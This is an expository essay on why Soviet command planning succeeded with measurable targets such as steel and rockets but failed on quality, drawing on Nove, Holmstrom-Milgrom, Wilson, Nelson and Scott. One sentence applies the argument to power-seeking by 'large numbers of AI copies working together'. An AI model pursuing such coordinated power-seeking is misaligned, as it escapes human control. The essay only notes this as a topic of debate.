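# Measurable Targets and the Success of Command Projects

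## Soviet output targets and the story of the nail factory

From about 1930 until 1991, the Soviet Union ran a command economy, in which a central authority tells producers what to make and allocates their inputs. It produced enough steel, weapons and space launches to make the country a superpower, but it did badly at quality, variety and making products that suited the people who had to use them.

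One explanation for the split is that officials in Moscow could check some results more easily than others. They could count tons of steel from a distance and see whether a rocket reached orbit, but they couldn't tell whether a pair of boots would last the winter. On this view, command works when the goal is a measurable target, one that a count or a clear pass-or-fail test can show has been met. The work is then legible, a term associated with the political scientist James Scott, meaning that someone far away can easily tell how it is going.

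Soviet planners had measurable targets almost everywhere, including in bootmaking, but a perfectly measurable target could still lead to bad boots. How a factory got its plan and what its manager stood to lose by missing it help explain why.

### The plan and the bonus

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set national priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which ministries and local authorities then divided among factories, farms and offices. According to Harrison's *Forging Success* (2009), industrial quotas were usually in roubles at fixed plan prices, while quotas for foodstuffs and timber were in weight or volume. Plans had the force of law. They were also nearly the only guide managers had, because officials fixed prices, so a shortage of an item did not raise its price.

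No central office could specify every size and grade of every product the country needed, so planners worked in totals, which they based largely on the previous year's returns. The most important total was gross output, the quantity or value of everything an enterprise produced. It was attractive because it could be summed across different products. A ministry could add the price of a lathe to the price of a boiler, but it could not add the lathe's precision to the boiler's safety. Ideally the total would have been the sum of what all the users wanted, but in practice the planners fixed the total and the manager had considerable freedom in how to meet it.

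A factory director who fell one per cent short of the output target in a month lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary, according to research from the 1950s that Harrison cites. But the share of earnings that came from bonuses varied a lot over time. Granick (1978), in *Economic Innovation and Economic Management*, put it at 4 per cent for managers and professional staff in heavy industry in the autumn of 1934, 11 per cent across industry in 1940, and two or three times the 1940 share during the war and just after it. It was down to 8.9 per cent in 1964 and back up to about 27.5 per cent in 1973. The money a factory could pay out in wages also depended on gross output per employee, so a director who neglected output soon had trouble keeping good workers. Granick concluded that between 1940 and 1965 a manager's lifetime earnings depended on almost nothing except fulfilling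 the gross output plan.

Soviet managers had reason to produce less than they could. Planners based each year's quota on the previous year's result (economists call this the ratchet effect), so a manager who beat his plan by a wide margin would face a higher target the next year. Weitzman's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* describes how a manager also tries to get an easier target by persuading his superiors that his output is likely to be small.

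### What is joke and what is documented

In the usual version of the nail story, Moscow sets a nail factory's quota by number, and the factory makes hundreds of thousands of tiny, useless nails. When Moscow changes the quota to weight, the factory makes a few enormous ones.

The enormous nail is a joke from a cartoon in *Krokodil*, the Soviet satirical magazine. The cartoon shows a single gigantic nail hanging in the air. A worker asks who needs such a thing, and the official beside him answers that that doesn't matter, because they have fulfilled the plan in one go. Contributors to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a website where readers check popular claims, date the cartoon to the fifth issue of 1954, though others have put it at about 1960.

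The story about small nails is slightly better documented. In 1957 *Newsweek* reported that a factory at Kuibyshev, on the Volga, had beaten its quota by making only small nails. When builders ran short of large ones, the authorities switched the quota from number to weight, and the manager switched entirely to large nails. He had never made medium ones because he saw no advantage in them. The report names a town, but it gives no source and does not name the manager. If the 1954 date is right, it appeared three years after the cartoon, so the reporter may have picked up a joke that was already going round. The factory may have existed, but the evidence for it is the *Newsweek* paragraph. None of the people who traced the story on Skeptics Stack Exchange produced a Soviet document about the factory.

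There is better evidence of the same behaviour in steel production. In July 1955 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told the party's Central Committee that the ministry in charge of steel had beaten its 1954 plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tons, but had fallen short by 155,000 tons on special sections that were already scarce, by 85,000 tons on rolled wire and by 25,000 tons on rolled wheels. *The Product Mix* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) reproduces the passage. The shortfalls total 265,000 tons, so the mills must have exceeded the plan for all other rolled products by about 438,000 tons.

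The British economist Alec Nove cited sheet steel, which mills rolled too thick because their plan was in tons, and sheet glass, which was too heavy for the same reason. He called such examples semi-anecdotal, but some came from Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader. In 1959 Khrushchev complained that chandeliers were too heavy because their plan was in tons, and that sofas were too big because theirs was in roubles. A contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange cites another example from the book *Planning Problems in the USSR*, in which a factory at Tambov avoided making better chemical equipment because it was lighter.

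Workmanship and spare parts suffered as well. Nutter and colleagues quote a *Pravda* editorial reporting that 28 per cent of one model of tractor from the Stalingrad plant failed inspection in the first nine months of 1956. Repair stations received pistons of one size and sleeves of another.

Nove cautioned against generalising too far from such complaints. The Soviet press aired failures that Western firms kept private, often because the leadership had decided to campaign about them. Half-trained workers would have spoiled a lot of goods under any system. He wrote that a visitor whose hotel door handle came off should not infer that Soviet locomotives were defective: "Door handles have no priority." Nutter and colleagues accepted most of this but thought the warning too strong, since Soviet goods were on the whole less varied and of lower quality than Western ones. They also repeated a Second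 World War anecdote about a Western military attaché who admired a Soviet anti-aircraft battery in action, then broke a dozen Soviet matches trying to light his pipe. Both industries had output plans, but the guns had priority, and military officers could refuse bad work.

### Changing the indicator

*The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (Nove, 1958) gave the general difficulty its lasting name. Nove argued, and developed the point in later writing, that the centre cannot make every choice and must leave some to the manager. With no market to guide him, the manager goes by whatever indicator his superiors judge him on. That indicator is a proxy, a measured quantity standing in for what is actually wanted. Many different product mixes will satisfy it, and the manager picks the easiest, which would be the mix users needed only by a remarkable coincidence.

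With sheet steel, the distortion follows directly from the unit used in the plan. A thousand tonnes rolled to a thickness of one millimetre covers about 127,000 square metres. Rolled to two millimetres, it covers half that area and takes less rolling, but earns the same credit under a plan in tonnes. If the plan is in square metres, the mill gains by rolling the steel too thin. Neither target gives the mill a reason to roll the steel to 1.2 millimetres when that is what a customer wanted.

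Planners responded by adding more indicators. But demands for lower costs made it harder to improve quality, and every extra item in the central plan gave planners more work and more chances to contradict themselves. When they left out an item, such as frying pans, factories tended to stop making it.

By the 1960s Soviet economists were saying much of this openly. *Liberman Proposal* (Liberman, 1962) called for fewer binding targets and for bonuses tied to profit. Three years later the premier, Alexei Kosygin, took up part of the idea. In *On Improving Industrial Management* (Kosygin, 1965), he conceded that gross output targets did not lead enterprises to make goods that people needed, and proposed to judge enterprises by the volume of goods they sold and by profit. An enterprise making shoddy goods would fail to sell them and so miss its plan.

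The sales target was a sensible idea, but it depended on buyers being able to refuse goods. Kushnirsky, who worked for almost 14 years at a Soviet planning research institute before emigrating, explains in *Soviet Planning* why they mostly couldn't. A factory that quarrelled with a powerful supplier risked missing its own plan, so purchasers accepted whatever terms suited the supplier. Sales targets therefore worked much like gross output targets. Managers turned to work that used a lot of materials and bought-in parts, because their cost counted towards sales. Suppose a workshop adds 20 roubles of work to 80 roubles of cloth and sells the coat for 100. If it uses cloth at 160 roubles instead, the same work earns 180 roubles towards the plan. Energy producers pressed as much power as they could on their customers, especially late in the year when they were in danger of missing the sales plan,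 and in 1974–75 the authorities abolished the sales target for electricity and gas.

Central planners responded to each problem by adding another control. They restored targets for labour productivity in 1973, and from 1976 they planned the share of output in the top quality class. The reform had cut the number of products they planned individually to around 2,700 by the end of the 1960s, but the plan for 1981 included about 4,000, almost exactly as many as before the reform.

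In 1979 the leadership demoted sales and put labour productivity, measured as net output per worker, at the centre of the bonus system. Net output leaves out bought-in materials, so the workshop no longer gains by using expensive cloth and gets credit for 20 roubles whichever cloth it uses. In principle, though, a manager can still gain by favouring products with high recorded value added per worker, whether or not anyone is short of them. Kushnirsky, writing in 1981, had little evidence yet of how the change worked in practice, but he described a wider cycle in which planners introduce an indicator as a remedy, its faults emerge, specialists write memos about them, and some years later another indicator replaces it.

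The general rule is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison, 2002) states it for Soviet production statistics: once an indicator is used to control behaviour, people's responses distort it.

According to Granick's history, Soviet managers' bonuses were small in the 1930s, and a manager's career depended on how his superiors judged his work overall, including things that no plan figure captured. He thought this was the main reason Soviet industry mastered one new product after another in that decade and did much worse at this later, when formulas had replaced judgement. His case is suggestive at best, since Soviet factories in the 1930s were also copying foreign designs wholesale. If he is right, though, relying more heavily on measured targets made the Soviet command economy worse at innovation.

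### Reports that were false

The heavy steel was real, but managers could also report goods that didn't exist. The practice was common enough to have its own word, *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison studied 59 trials from 1946–47 and 88 cases that party investigators upheld between 1943 and 1962. Where he could measure the fraud against the plan, it averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party cases. These cases can't show how common lying was, because they include only the fraud that was discovered. Émigrés whom Western researchers interviewed thought that small deceptions were everywhere and large ones rare.

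Even tank production could be misreported. In 1943 tank factory no. 255, in Cheliabinsk, reported that it had met its August plan in full, but it didn't finish the August tanks until 15 September. At the end of September it was 44 per cent short of that month's plan. The provincial party secretary, whose own reputation was at stake, told the director to catch up quietly, and on 2 October the factory reported 100.3 per cent. It didn't reach that figure until 15 October, and by then it had won third prize in a national competition between factories. The prize probably exposed the deception, because the workers knew they hadn't earned it and grumbled.

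The tanks at least arrived. In the last days of 1960, officials in the same city certified 36 blocks of flats as finished even though they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some lacked roofs. Anyone at the site could see this, but officials in Moscow saw only a number, reported by people who gained from making it large.

A target can serve both as an incentive to work toward a goal and as a measure of progress toward it. Soviet planners used the same figures for both purposes, and the more they relied on them as incentives, the less they could trust them as measures of progress.

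### Three strengths of the claim

The failures had numerical targets too, so having a number did not set the successes apart. Measurable targets might still be part of the explanation, depending on how strong the claim is. The modest version is that they help. Other things equal, people under orders do better at work that someone far away can check. A bolder version is that command cannot succeed without measurable targets, but a single clear success at something nobody could count or test would refute it.

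Soviet grain output is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that measurable targets are enough for success. Planners measured both grain and steel in tons. The plan for 1959–65 called for 86 to 91 million tons of steel in its final year, and the mills produced 91 million. It also called for at least 164 million tons of grain, but the 1965 harvest was about 121 million, less than in 1958. One poor harvest proves little by itself, but in this case a measurable target was clearly not enough to raise output.

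The explanation has also been used in the debate about attempts to gain power, whether by a political faction or by large numbers of AI copies working together. Command should suit these attempts if the steps towards power are easy to measure, and suit them badly if the steps are as hard to measure as the quality of a pair of boots.

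## The view that command succeeds where results can be checked

Economists call a result observable if the buyer can see it, and verifiable if the buyer can also prove it to a third party, such as a court or a minister. Harrison and Markevich, in *The Soviet Market for Weapons*, apply this distinction to Soviet arms factories. Army buyers could see both how many guns a factory had delivered and how good they were, but the number was much easier to prove. A factory could therefore get away with skimping on some of the guns if it delivered the full number in the contract, even when the army knew.

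On this view, the success of command depends on how easily an outsider can check the result. Quantity is usually easier to check than quality. Anyone can recount a shipment of boots, and two people who do so should get the same answer. To prove that the boots are bad, the buyer needs an agreed standard, a test and a fair sample, and the factory can still blame the way the soldier used them. Some faults also take months of wear to appear. There are exceptions, since a laboratory can quickly test the purity of an acid, while it is hard to measure how much timber is lying in a remote forest.

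Shoppers need less proof, because someone who dislikes a pair of boots can buy a different make next time without convincing anybody. The minister in charge of footwear never wears the boots, so he depends on reports, and a count of pairs reaches him with less distortion than a soldier's complaint about wet feet. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, makes a related point about private schools and hospitals, whose aims are also vague. In a competitive market they don't need to define success, because they either survive or fail. He adds that most of their managers don't want to wait to find out which, and track rough proxies in the meantime, so the difference from government is one of degree.

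Clear results help every sort of organisation, so they can explain the peculiar pattern of Soviet successes only if command depends on them more than markets do.

### Paying for what can be measured

The best-known formal argument comes from the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They asked why so many employees earn a fixed wage even when the employer has a good measure of part of their work. Their answer was that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one pulls effort away from the others.

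In the model, a boss hires a worker but can't see how the worker divides the day. The boss can measure the results of some tasks, though luck affects the measurements, and can't measure the results of others. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus, which is a set rate times the measured result. In the version that matters most here, an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another, so the worker cares only about the total hours. Up to a certain number of hours, workers will work for the fixed wage alone and divide their time however the boss asks. They dislike uncertain pay, so attaching a bonus to a noisy measure is expensive, but the main result holds without this assumption.

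Suppose a bootmaker is willing to work ten hours a day. The value of the day's output is the square root of the product of the hours spent on quantity and the hours spent on quality. An even split gives √(5 × 5), or 5. Nine hours on quantity and one on quality gives only 3. The boss pays a fixed wage and asks for an even split, so the day's output is worth 5.

Now the boss adds a bonus for each pair of boots, large enough that the bootmaker works 14 hours. An hour spent on quality is just as tiring as before but earns no bonus, so all 14 hours go into quantity. The boss pays extra for a longer day, but its output is worth √(14 × 0), which is 0. Even a tiny bonus would have moved all the hours into quantity. If the boss could measure quality and pay for it at the same rate, the bootmaker would again be willing to divide the time evenly, and 14 hours would produce output worth 7.

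The collapse to zero depends on the strong assumptions that boots are worthless if nobody spends time on quality and that the worker finds the two tasks interchangeable. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general result for a builder renovating someone's house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without that care, the best bonus for finishing on time is zero. They point out that penalties for lateness are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, and surprisingly rare in home renovation.

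When the tasks are less interchangeable, the best bonus usually shrinks instead of disappearing. Leaving risk aside, the best bonus for an extra hour of measured work is the value of that hour minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If an extra hour on quantity is worth 10 roubles and displaces half an hour on quality, which is worth 16 roubles an hour, the best bonus is 10 − 8 = 2 roubles. If quality were worth 24 roubles an hour, the best bonus would be −2 roubles, so the boss should charge the worker for extra output. If work on the measured task makes the other task easier, the boss should pay more than 10 roubles, because the bonus then encourages both.

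Holmstrom and Milgrom had in mind a dispute over whether to pay American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, both sides could be right. Teachers can also cheat, as one in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave her geography pupils answers to the state's basic skills test to improve her own rating.

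Fast-food chains offer some evidence for the model. A franchisee, who runs a restaurant as an independent business, pays the chain at most 10 per cent of sales and keeps the rest. The manager of an almost identical restaurant that the chain owns typically gets no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the long-term value of the business bears the loss, so strong rewards for sales are fairly safe. A hired manager with the same rewards might let the restaurant deteriorate. The example fits the model well, but Holmstrom and Milgrom chose it after the fact.

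The model implies that the centre of a command economy can safely apply strong pressure only when it can measure everything important. If it can't, it should ease off. Soviet planners often did the opposite by putting heavy weight on gross output. The model also fits Granick's view that Soviet industry was better at innovation before bonus formulas replaced judgement.

Easing off has drawbacks, though. The fixed wage worked in the example because the bootmaker was willing to work ten hours and the boss knew how to divide them. A planner responsible for thousands of factories could not count on either condition.

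Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss two other remedies. The boss can split the job, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with a strong bonus, and another person the rest. This might work in a school, where different teachers could cover basic skills and higher-order thinking at different times of day, but not when the same worker decides how fast and how carefully to stitch. The boss can also forbid distractions, for example by banning personal telephone calls when a clerk's work can't be measured well enough to reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies are often a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. Command therefore has a tool for such work, although banning calls doesn't show whether the clerk's work is useful.

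### Four kinds of agency

Wilson's work on bureaucracy extends the argument to whole organisations. He distinguished an agency's outputs (what its staff do all day) from its outcomes (the difference this makes to the world). Managers may be able to observe both, one or neither.

| Kind of agency | Outputs observable? | Outcomes observable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | An office that pays state pensions |
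| Procedural | Yes | No | A workplace safety inspectorate |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | A police force on patrol |

Managers in a pensions office can watch clerks process claims and check whether the right payment arrives on time. The head of a safety inspectorate can see whether inspectors visit factories and fill in the forms correctly, but will struggle to show that fewer workers fall ill as a result. A general can't follow every platoon through a battle but can see who holds the town at the end. In peacetime the same army is a procedural agency, like the inspectorate, because the general can watch the drill but can't tell whether it would win a war.

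A steel mill is close to a production agency, so central command should suit it. Rocket designers are closer to a craft agency. An official who couldn't follow their calculations could still see whether the rocket flew, so he could leave the method to them and judge the result. This differs from command by detailed plan, and it relies on skill and professional standards that a target can't create. On this view, central command should work worst in coping agencies, where an official can check neither the work nor its results.

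Police forces produce plenty of figures, but Wilson thought that no real measure of their overall success existed, because crime in a large city depends on much besides the police. The usual proxies, such as response times and arrest rates, measure what officers do and may have no connection with public safety. A police chief ordered to raise the arrest rate may therefore meet the target without making the public safer, much as a bootmaker paid by the pair can earn more by making worse boots faster.

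Wilson's remedy was to measure on a much smaller scale. Police could pick one neighbourhood and a specific problem in it, such as a bar with frequent brawls or a bus stop where people felt threatened. They could then pay a resident to count the drug dealers on the street at set times, or survey the neighbours before and after trying a solution. He accepted that such figures might improve while the citywide crime rate got worse. He also expected only a minority of police chiefs to want to do this, partly because it takes a lot of time watching and talking to people. If he was right, some results that seem unmeasurable from headquarters can be measured locally. Command would still have a problem, because headquarters would have to trust the person doing the counting.

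### The moon and the ghetto

When President John F. Kennedy asked Congress in 1961 to commit to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the Earth" before the end of the decade, no American had yet orbited the planet. According to MIT Technology Review, NASA didn't really know whether it could do this in time. But it would be clear at the end of the decade whether NASA had succeeded.

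In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a society that could put people on the moon couldn't provide safety, health and a good education to many of its poorest members. An important part of his answer, according to *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* in Issues in Science and Technology, was that nobody had strong know-how about such tangled problems. On this account, more money and firmer orders would not have been enough, because the people receiving the orders wouldn't have known what to do.

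Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, tentatively explains why know-how grows so much faster in some fields than in others. Fields advance quickly when people can try out a well-defined change and get "sharp and reliable feedback" on whether it worked. Aircraft designers could test a wing in a wind tunnel, and chemical engineers could build a small pilot plant before a full-sized one. Such tests are useful only if their results also hold outside controlled conditions and other people can repeat them. Over time, the results contribute to an applied science, which helps people choose better things to try.

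Nelson points out that people can make progress this way without understanding why something works. Sailors learned that citrus fruit prevented scurvy long before anyone discovered vitamins. It helped that the instruction to drink lime juice was hard to get badly wrong.

No comparable instruction exists for teaching a class of thirty children. What works for one teacher may fail for another, and it's hard to say which parts of a successful lesson made it succeed. For many years, schools of education reported methods that had worked in their laboratory schools, but other schools had trouble reproducing the results. The lasting effects of a new method may take years to appear. Large statistical studies find that children with richer and better-educated parents do better at school, but a head teacher can't do much with that. Nelson returned to the question in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*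 (2011) and still saw little progress in how people educate children, in contrast to great advances against disease.

In *Nature* in 2008, Nelson and the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz turned this line of thought into three rules for identifying social problems that a technology can fix. Their main example, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, is the contrast between vaccination and the teaching of reading.

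The first rule is that the technology itself must produce most of the effect that solves the problem. A vaccine works mostly on its own once injected, so it succeeds even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call America's "notoriously dysfunctional" health care system. A reading scheme, by contrast, depends on the teacher who uses it and on the child paying attention.

The second rule, the closest to the idea of a measurable target, is that people must be able to judge the effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Sarewitz and Nelson think clear benefits let doctors, parents, insurers, manufacturers and regulators coordinate. Vaccines have always met opposition, but it hasn't stopped their long-term advance, partly because their effectiveness is hard to dispute. No method of teaching reading has won lasting dominance, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence of improvement even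 over a century.

The third rule is that research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Trial and error guided by folk wisdom gave vaccination such a core more than two hundred years ago, and researchers have built on it ever since, but reading still has no such core. When a problem doesn't satisfy the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson advise governments to present research on it as a long-term search for understanding with a significant chance of failure, and not to promise a solution soon.

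A project could satisfy the second rule and fail the other two. Everybody can agree on whether a patient with advanced cancer has survived for ten years without knowing how to cure the disease. So Nelson's work supports the claim that checkable results help, but gives a reason to doubt that they are enough.

The rules are also loose, and the conclusions depend a lot on who applies them. Hill explains in *Three rules for technological fixes*, a blog post on the *Nature* article, that Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and concluded that research should favour machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over low-carbon energy. Since then solar panels have become much cheaper, while air capture remains small and expensive. One could argue that solar panels fitted the rules all along, since they had a standardised core and a clear measure in the cost of a unit of electricity.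 *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, 2016) describes the original version as a broad rule of thumb resting on an implicit theory, and proposes treating the rules more formally, as one screening step within a wider process for choosing technologies.

Nelson's argument isn't specifically about command, either. He describes know-how as the product of many people trying different things and competing, and thinks the system as a whole can't be regarded as planned. Clear feedback would help a private aircraft company as much as a Soviet design bureau. The claim about command therefore also depends on the earlier argument that a distant authority needs checkable results more than other organisers do.

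### Two uses of a target

Holmstrom and Milgrom treat results as an incentive, while Nelson treats them as information that people use to learn whether what they are trying works. Both arguments support the same broad claim, but they don't always apply to the same projects.

The multitask model covers only the incentive use. Its bootmaker already knows what an hour of each kind of work will produce, and decides once how to divide the day. Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown earlier that the outcome is the same if the worker acts continuously and can watch results build up. Under the best contract, the worker keeps effort constant whatever the results so far, because there is nothing to learn from them. The model therefore doesn't cover a rocket engineer who needs test results to find out why the last engine exploded.

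A result can serve as the basis for an incentive only if it is hard to fake and whoever pays the reward can verify it. To be useful for learning, it needs to arrive quickly and give some clue about causes, but only the people doing the work have to be able to see it. Nelson describes a surgeon who notices that an operation is going slightly wrong but can't say what looks wrong. That information is valuable to the surgeon, but a hospital manager could not base a bonus on it.

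The moon landing was an excellent test of whether NASA had done its job, but engineers could learn little during the work from a single pass or fail eight years after Kennedy's speech. They needed thousands of smaller tests of engines, valves and guidance equipment. A decisive test at the end of a project is therefore weak evidence that the project had good feedback along the way.

If clear tests help mainly by strengthening incentives, they should help most where people would otherwise shirk or cheat, and add little for scientists racing to build a bomb in wartime, who are already motivated. If they help mainly by providing information, even the most dedicated team should benefit, and orders from above may have little to do with the successes.

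### What else the successes had in common

The main objection is that successful command projects differed from failures in much more than measurability. A Soviet weapons programme with a clear final test often also had first claim on scarce materials, some of the country's best engineers and the personal attention of the leadership. Its customer was an army that could refuse bad goods. A boot factory had none of these advantages, and any of them might explain why its products were worse.

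Nelson accepts that some fields of technology have progressed faster because people spent more on them. Treatments for certain tropical diseases, for example, have lagged because drug companies expected little profit in poor countries and governments paid for little research. But he doesn't think money explains everything. When he wrote in 2002, doctors could cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but had no comparably effective treatment for breast cancer, although anyone who found one would have made a fortune. Yaqub (2015) similarly attributes part of the uneven progress to politics and society and a good deal of it to the uneven growth of knowledge.

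The famous American projects raise the same difficulty. Mowery, Nelson and Martin argue that the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon programme are misleading models for climate policy. The government was in effect the only customer for both, and its job was done once the projects worked. Climate policy, by contrast, depends on millions of households and firms each deciding whether to buy something like a cleaner heater. Both projects had a decisive test, but they also had a single rich customer that badly wanted the result.

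Measurability and priority may also cause each other. Politicians like projects whose success they can display, so a clear goal may attract money. That money pays for test stands and instruments, which make progress easier to measure. If a project with a clear goal succeeds because it wins the leadership's favour, measurability is a cause of its success, but neither the multitask model nor Nelson's account of learning explains how it contributes to that success.

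To separate these causes, one could compare projects that had only one of the two advantages. Some had the leadership's full support but a goal that nobody could check, while others had a clear count or test but low priority. If measurability matters more, the second group should do better. A factory that made both military and civilian goods would also be useful, especially if its output targets for both were similar, because the two kinds of goods would have the same managers and town but different customers.

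It is just as important to compare command with other ways of organising the work. Suppose that command succeeds in eight out of ten projects with checkable results and three out of ten without, while private firms succeed in nine and four. The gap is five in both cases, so command does not depend on checkable results any more than private firms do. A wider gap under command would support the claim. Dan Honig's study of foreign aid projects comes close to this design, because it examines whether tight control from headquarters does more harm when results are hard to verify.

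Any such test has to avoid hindsight, because it's easy to call a goal clear once we know the rocket flew. Researchers would need to rate how checkable each goal was from documents written before anyone knew the outcome. They would also need to include projects that leaders cancelled or abandoned, since failures are less likely to be remembered.

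## James Scott on what states can see and what they miss

Wilson and Nelson mostly assumed that some results are easier to check than others, while James Scott was more interested in how results become easy to check. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he argued that states have often had to remake a place before officials could understand it from a distance. Villagers had arranged their land, names and measures to suit themselves, and these arrangements differed from village to village. In eighteenth-century France, a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil, so a minister could learn little from a report in pintes unless he knew where it came from.

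Scott uses the term "legibility" for the standard units, maps and registers that let a clerk in the capital compare different places. He also uses it for rebuilding those places to match the records.

### The German forest

Scott opens with the forests of Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. The rulers wanted a steady income from timber and worried that the supply would run out. Villagers also used the forests for grazing, fodder, fruit, resin and medicinal plants, but these uses brought the treasury very little, so state foresters concentrated on wood.

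Foresters at first divided a forest into as many plots as a tree took years to mature, and felled one plot a year. This gave an uneven income because the large trees weren't evenly spread. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann then worked out a way to count the trees by size. His assistants walked through a sample plot side by side, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered the right nail into every tree they passed. Each man started with a known number of nails of each colour, so Beckmann could subtract the ones left over to find how many trees of each size the plot contained. Other foresters calculated how much wood a standard tree of each size and age would yield, and multiplied that by the number of trees.

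A natural forest was still hard to count, so the foresters began to replace it. They cleared the undergrowth and planted straight rows of trees of the same age and species, often Norway spruce. An official could now estimate the timber in a large tract from a map and a table, and inexperienced crews could fell it by following simple rules.

DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review of Scott's book, says that owners' profits from the new forests grew for the first century or so. The villagers lost their grazing and medicines, but these losses didn't appear in the accounts.

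The harm to the timber itself became obvious only after the foresters had planted a second crop of conifers. Spruce takes around 80 years to reach felling age, so the men who planted the first crop were dead by then. That crop had grown in soil that the old mixed forest had built up over centuries. The foresters had removed the dead wood and undergrowth that fed this soil and sheltered insects, birds and mammals. Trees of one age and species also blew down together in storms, and pests that fed on spruce had an almost unlimited supply. Scott quotes a forester's estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced timber production by 20 to 30 per cent. In some places foresters later put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies, which schoolchildren looked after, to replace what the old forest had provided naturally.

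The estimate is one specialist's summary, and Scott offers the story as a parable. But the mechanism differs from the one in the multitask model, because the foresters removed what they weren't counting rather than just neglecting it, and the timber turned out to depend on it. Their count of the trees was accurate all along, so they would not have foreseen the problem by counting better.

### Land on a map

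Scott tells a similar story about village land rights, which Lee and Zhang (2013) summarise in *The Art of Counting the Governed*. Before the state intervened, anyone might be allowed to gather firewood from the village woods for their family's needs, but not to sell it. In a shortage, a woman who had married into the village but had no children yet might have to return to her parents. To apply such rules, people had to know who was related to whom and how many children each household had, but not who "owned" each piece of ground.

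A tax office did need to know this, because it had to send the bill to somebody. Surveyors measured the plots, drew their boundaries on a cadastral map, and linked each plot to one name in a property register. Assessors estimated what the land could produce, and the named person owed a share of it. The register had no column for a neighbour's right to graze animals after the harvest. Once courts and tax offices relied on these crude records, the records changed the village, because a villager with such a right had trouble defending it and the person named in the register had good reason to act as the sole owner.

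People also change their behavior in response to how they are assessed. From the 1790s until the early twentieth century, France taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, which an official could count from the street. This number was a reasonable proxy for the size of a house, but peasants began building houses with as few openings as possible. Scott says the effects on their health lasted for more than a century. The government could make up the lost revenue by raising the tax on each opening, so it had no financial reason to notice the harm.

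Lee and Zhang add a Soviet example from Central Asia in the 1920s, where the new government required couples to register their marriages and supply evidence of their ages. Exact ages had mattered little there until then, especially for women. Many men avoided the registry and went to a mullah instead.

### Knowledge that rules leave out

Scott uses "metis", a Greek word for the cunning of Odysseus, for the knowledge that such schemes destroy or ignore. He means practical skill that people acquire by doing something repeatedly in a particular place and can seldom write down as rules.

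One of Scott's examples comes from the Malaysian village where he had lived. Red ants were ruining the fruit on a mango tree. Mat Isa, an elderly villager, knew that the small black ants at the back of his compound were enemies of the red ants, and that they liked to lay their eggs in the curled fallen leaves of the nipah palm. He laid out dried fronds, waited some weeks until they were full of eggs, and leaned them against the mango tree. The black ants defeated the red ants and left the unripe mangoes alone. An agriculture ministry could not have turned this into an instruction for every mango grower, because it depended on the ants and palms that happened to be nearby.

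Scott thinks that formal organisations need metis too. He writes that formal order is "always and to some degree parasitic on informal processes" that its rules don't recognise. Paris taxi drivers sometimes pressured the authorities by obeying every rule in the traffic code, which brought traffic to a halt. He also describes an East German factory that depended on two employees whose real work wasn't on its organisation chart. One kept the old machines running by improvising repairs. The other stockpiled things like soap powder and good wine, and drove around trading them for parts the plan had failed to supply. The factory reported its output as if it had followed the plan, so an official reading the figures would have concluded that the plan worked.

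### Four conditions for disaster

Scott thinks a full disaster needs four things at once. The state must have made society legible, with tools such as maps and registers. Its leaders must believe in what he calls high modernism, a strong confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific principles. The state must also be authoritarian enough to force the design on people, and those people must be too weak to resist. Legibility doesn't usually lead to catastrophe by itself. Scott regards it as an ordinary part of modern government, as necessary to a welfare state as to a dictatorship.

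All four conditions were largely present in Tanzania between 1973 and 1976, when Julius Nyerere's government moved about five million people into new villages. Nyerere argued that the state couldn't bring schools, clean water or electricity to scattered homesteads. It was also easier to tax people who lived together. In Scott's account, which DeLong quotes, farmers ended up on poor or unfamiliar soil, too far from their fields to guard the crops, and disease spread among the crowded people and animals. An official counting families in villages would still have recorded a great success. Scott thought the results would have been worse if the state had been stronger or the peasants less practised at running away, smuggling and working slowly, which fits his fourth condition.

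The Soviet collective farm is harder to classify as a success or a failure. Scott accepted that it might have failed as a way of growing food, and that millions of people died during collectivisation. But he thought it had worked by Stalin's standards, because it let the state decide what peasants planted, take a large share of the grain and break the countryside's power to resist.

### What simplification is good for

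Scott thought that central direction sometimes works. He wrote that space exploration, flood control, transport networks and aircraft manufacture may need a huge organisation that a few experts coordinate closely. Controlling an epidemic requires a centre that receives standard reports from hundreds of places, because no single doctor would see the pattern. He thought the same methods were hopeless for cooking a really good meal or performing surgery.

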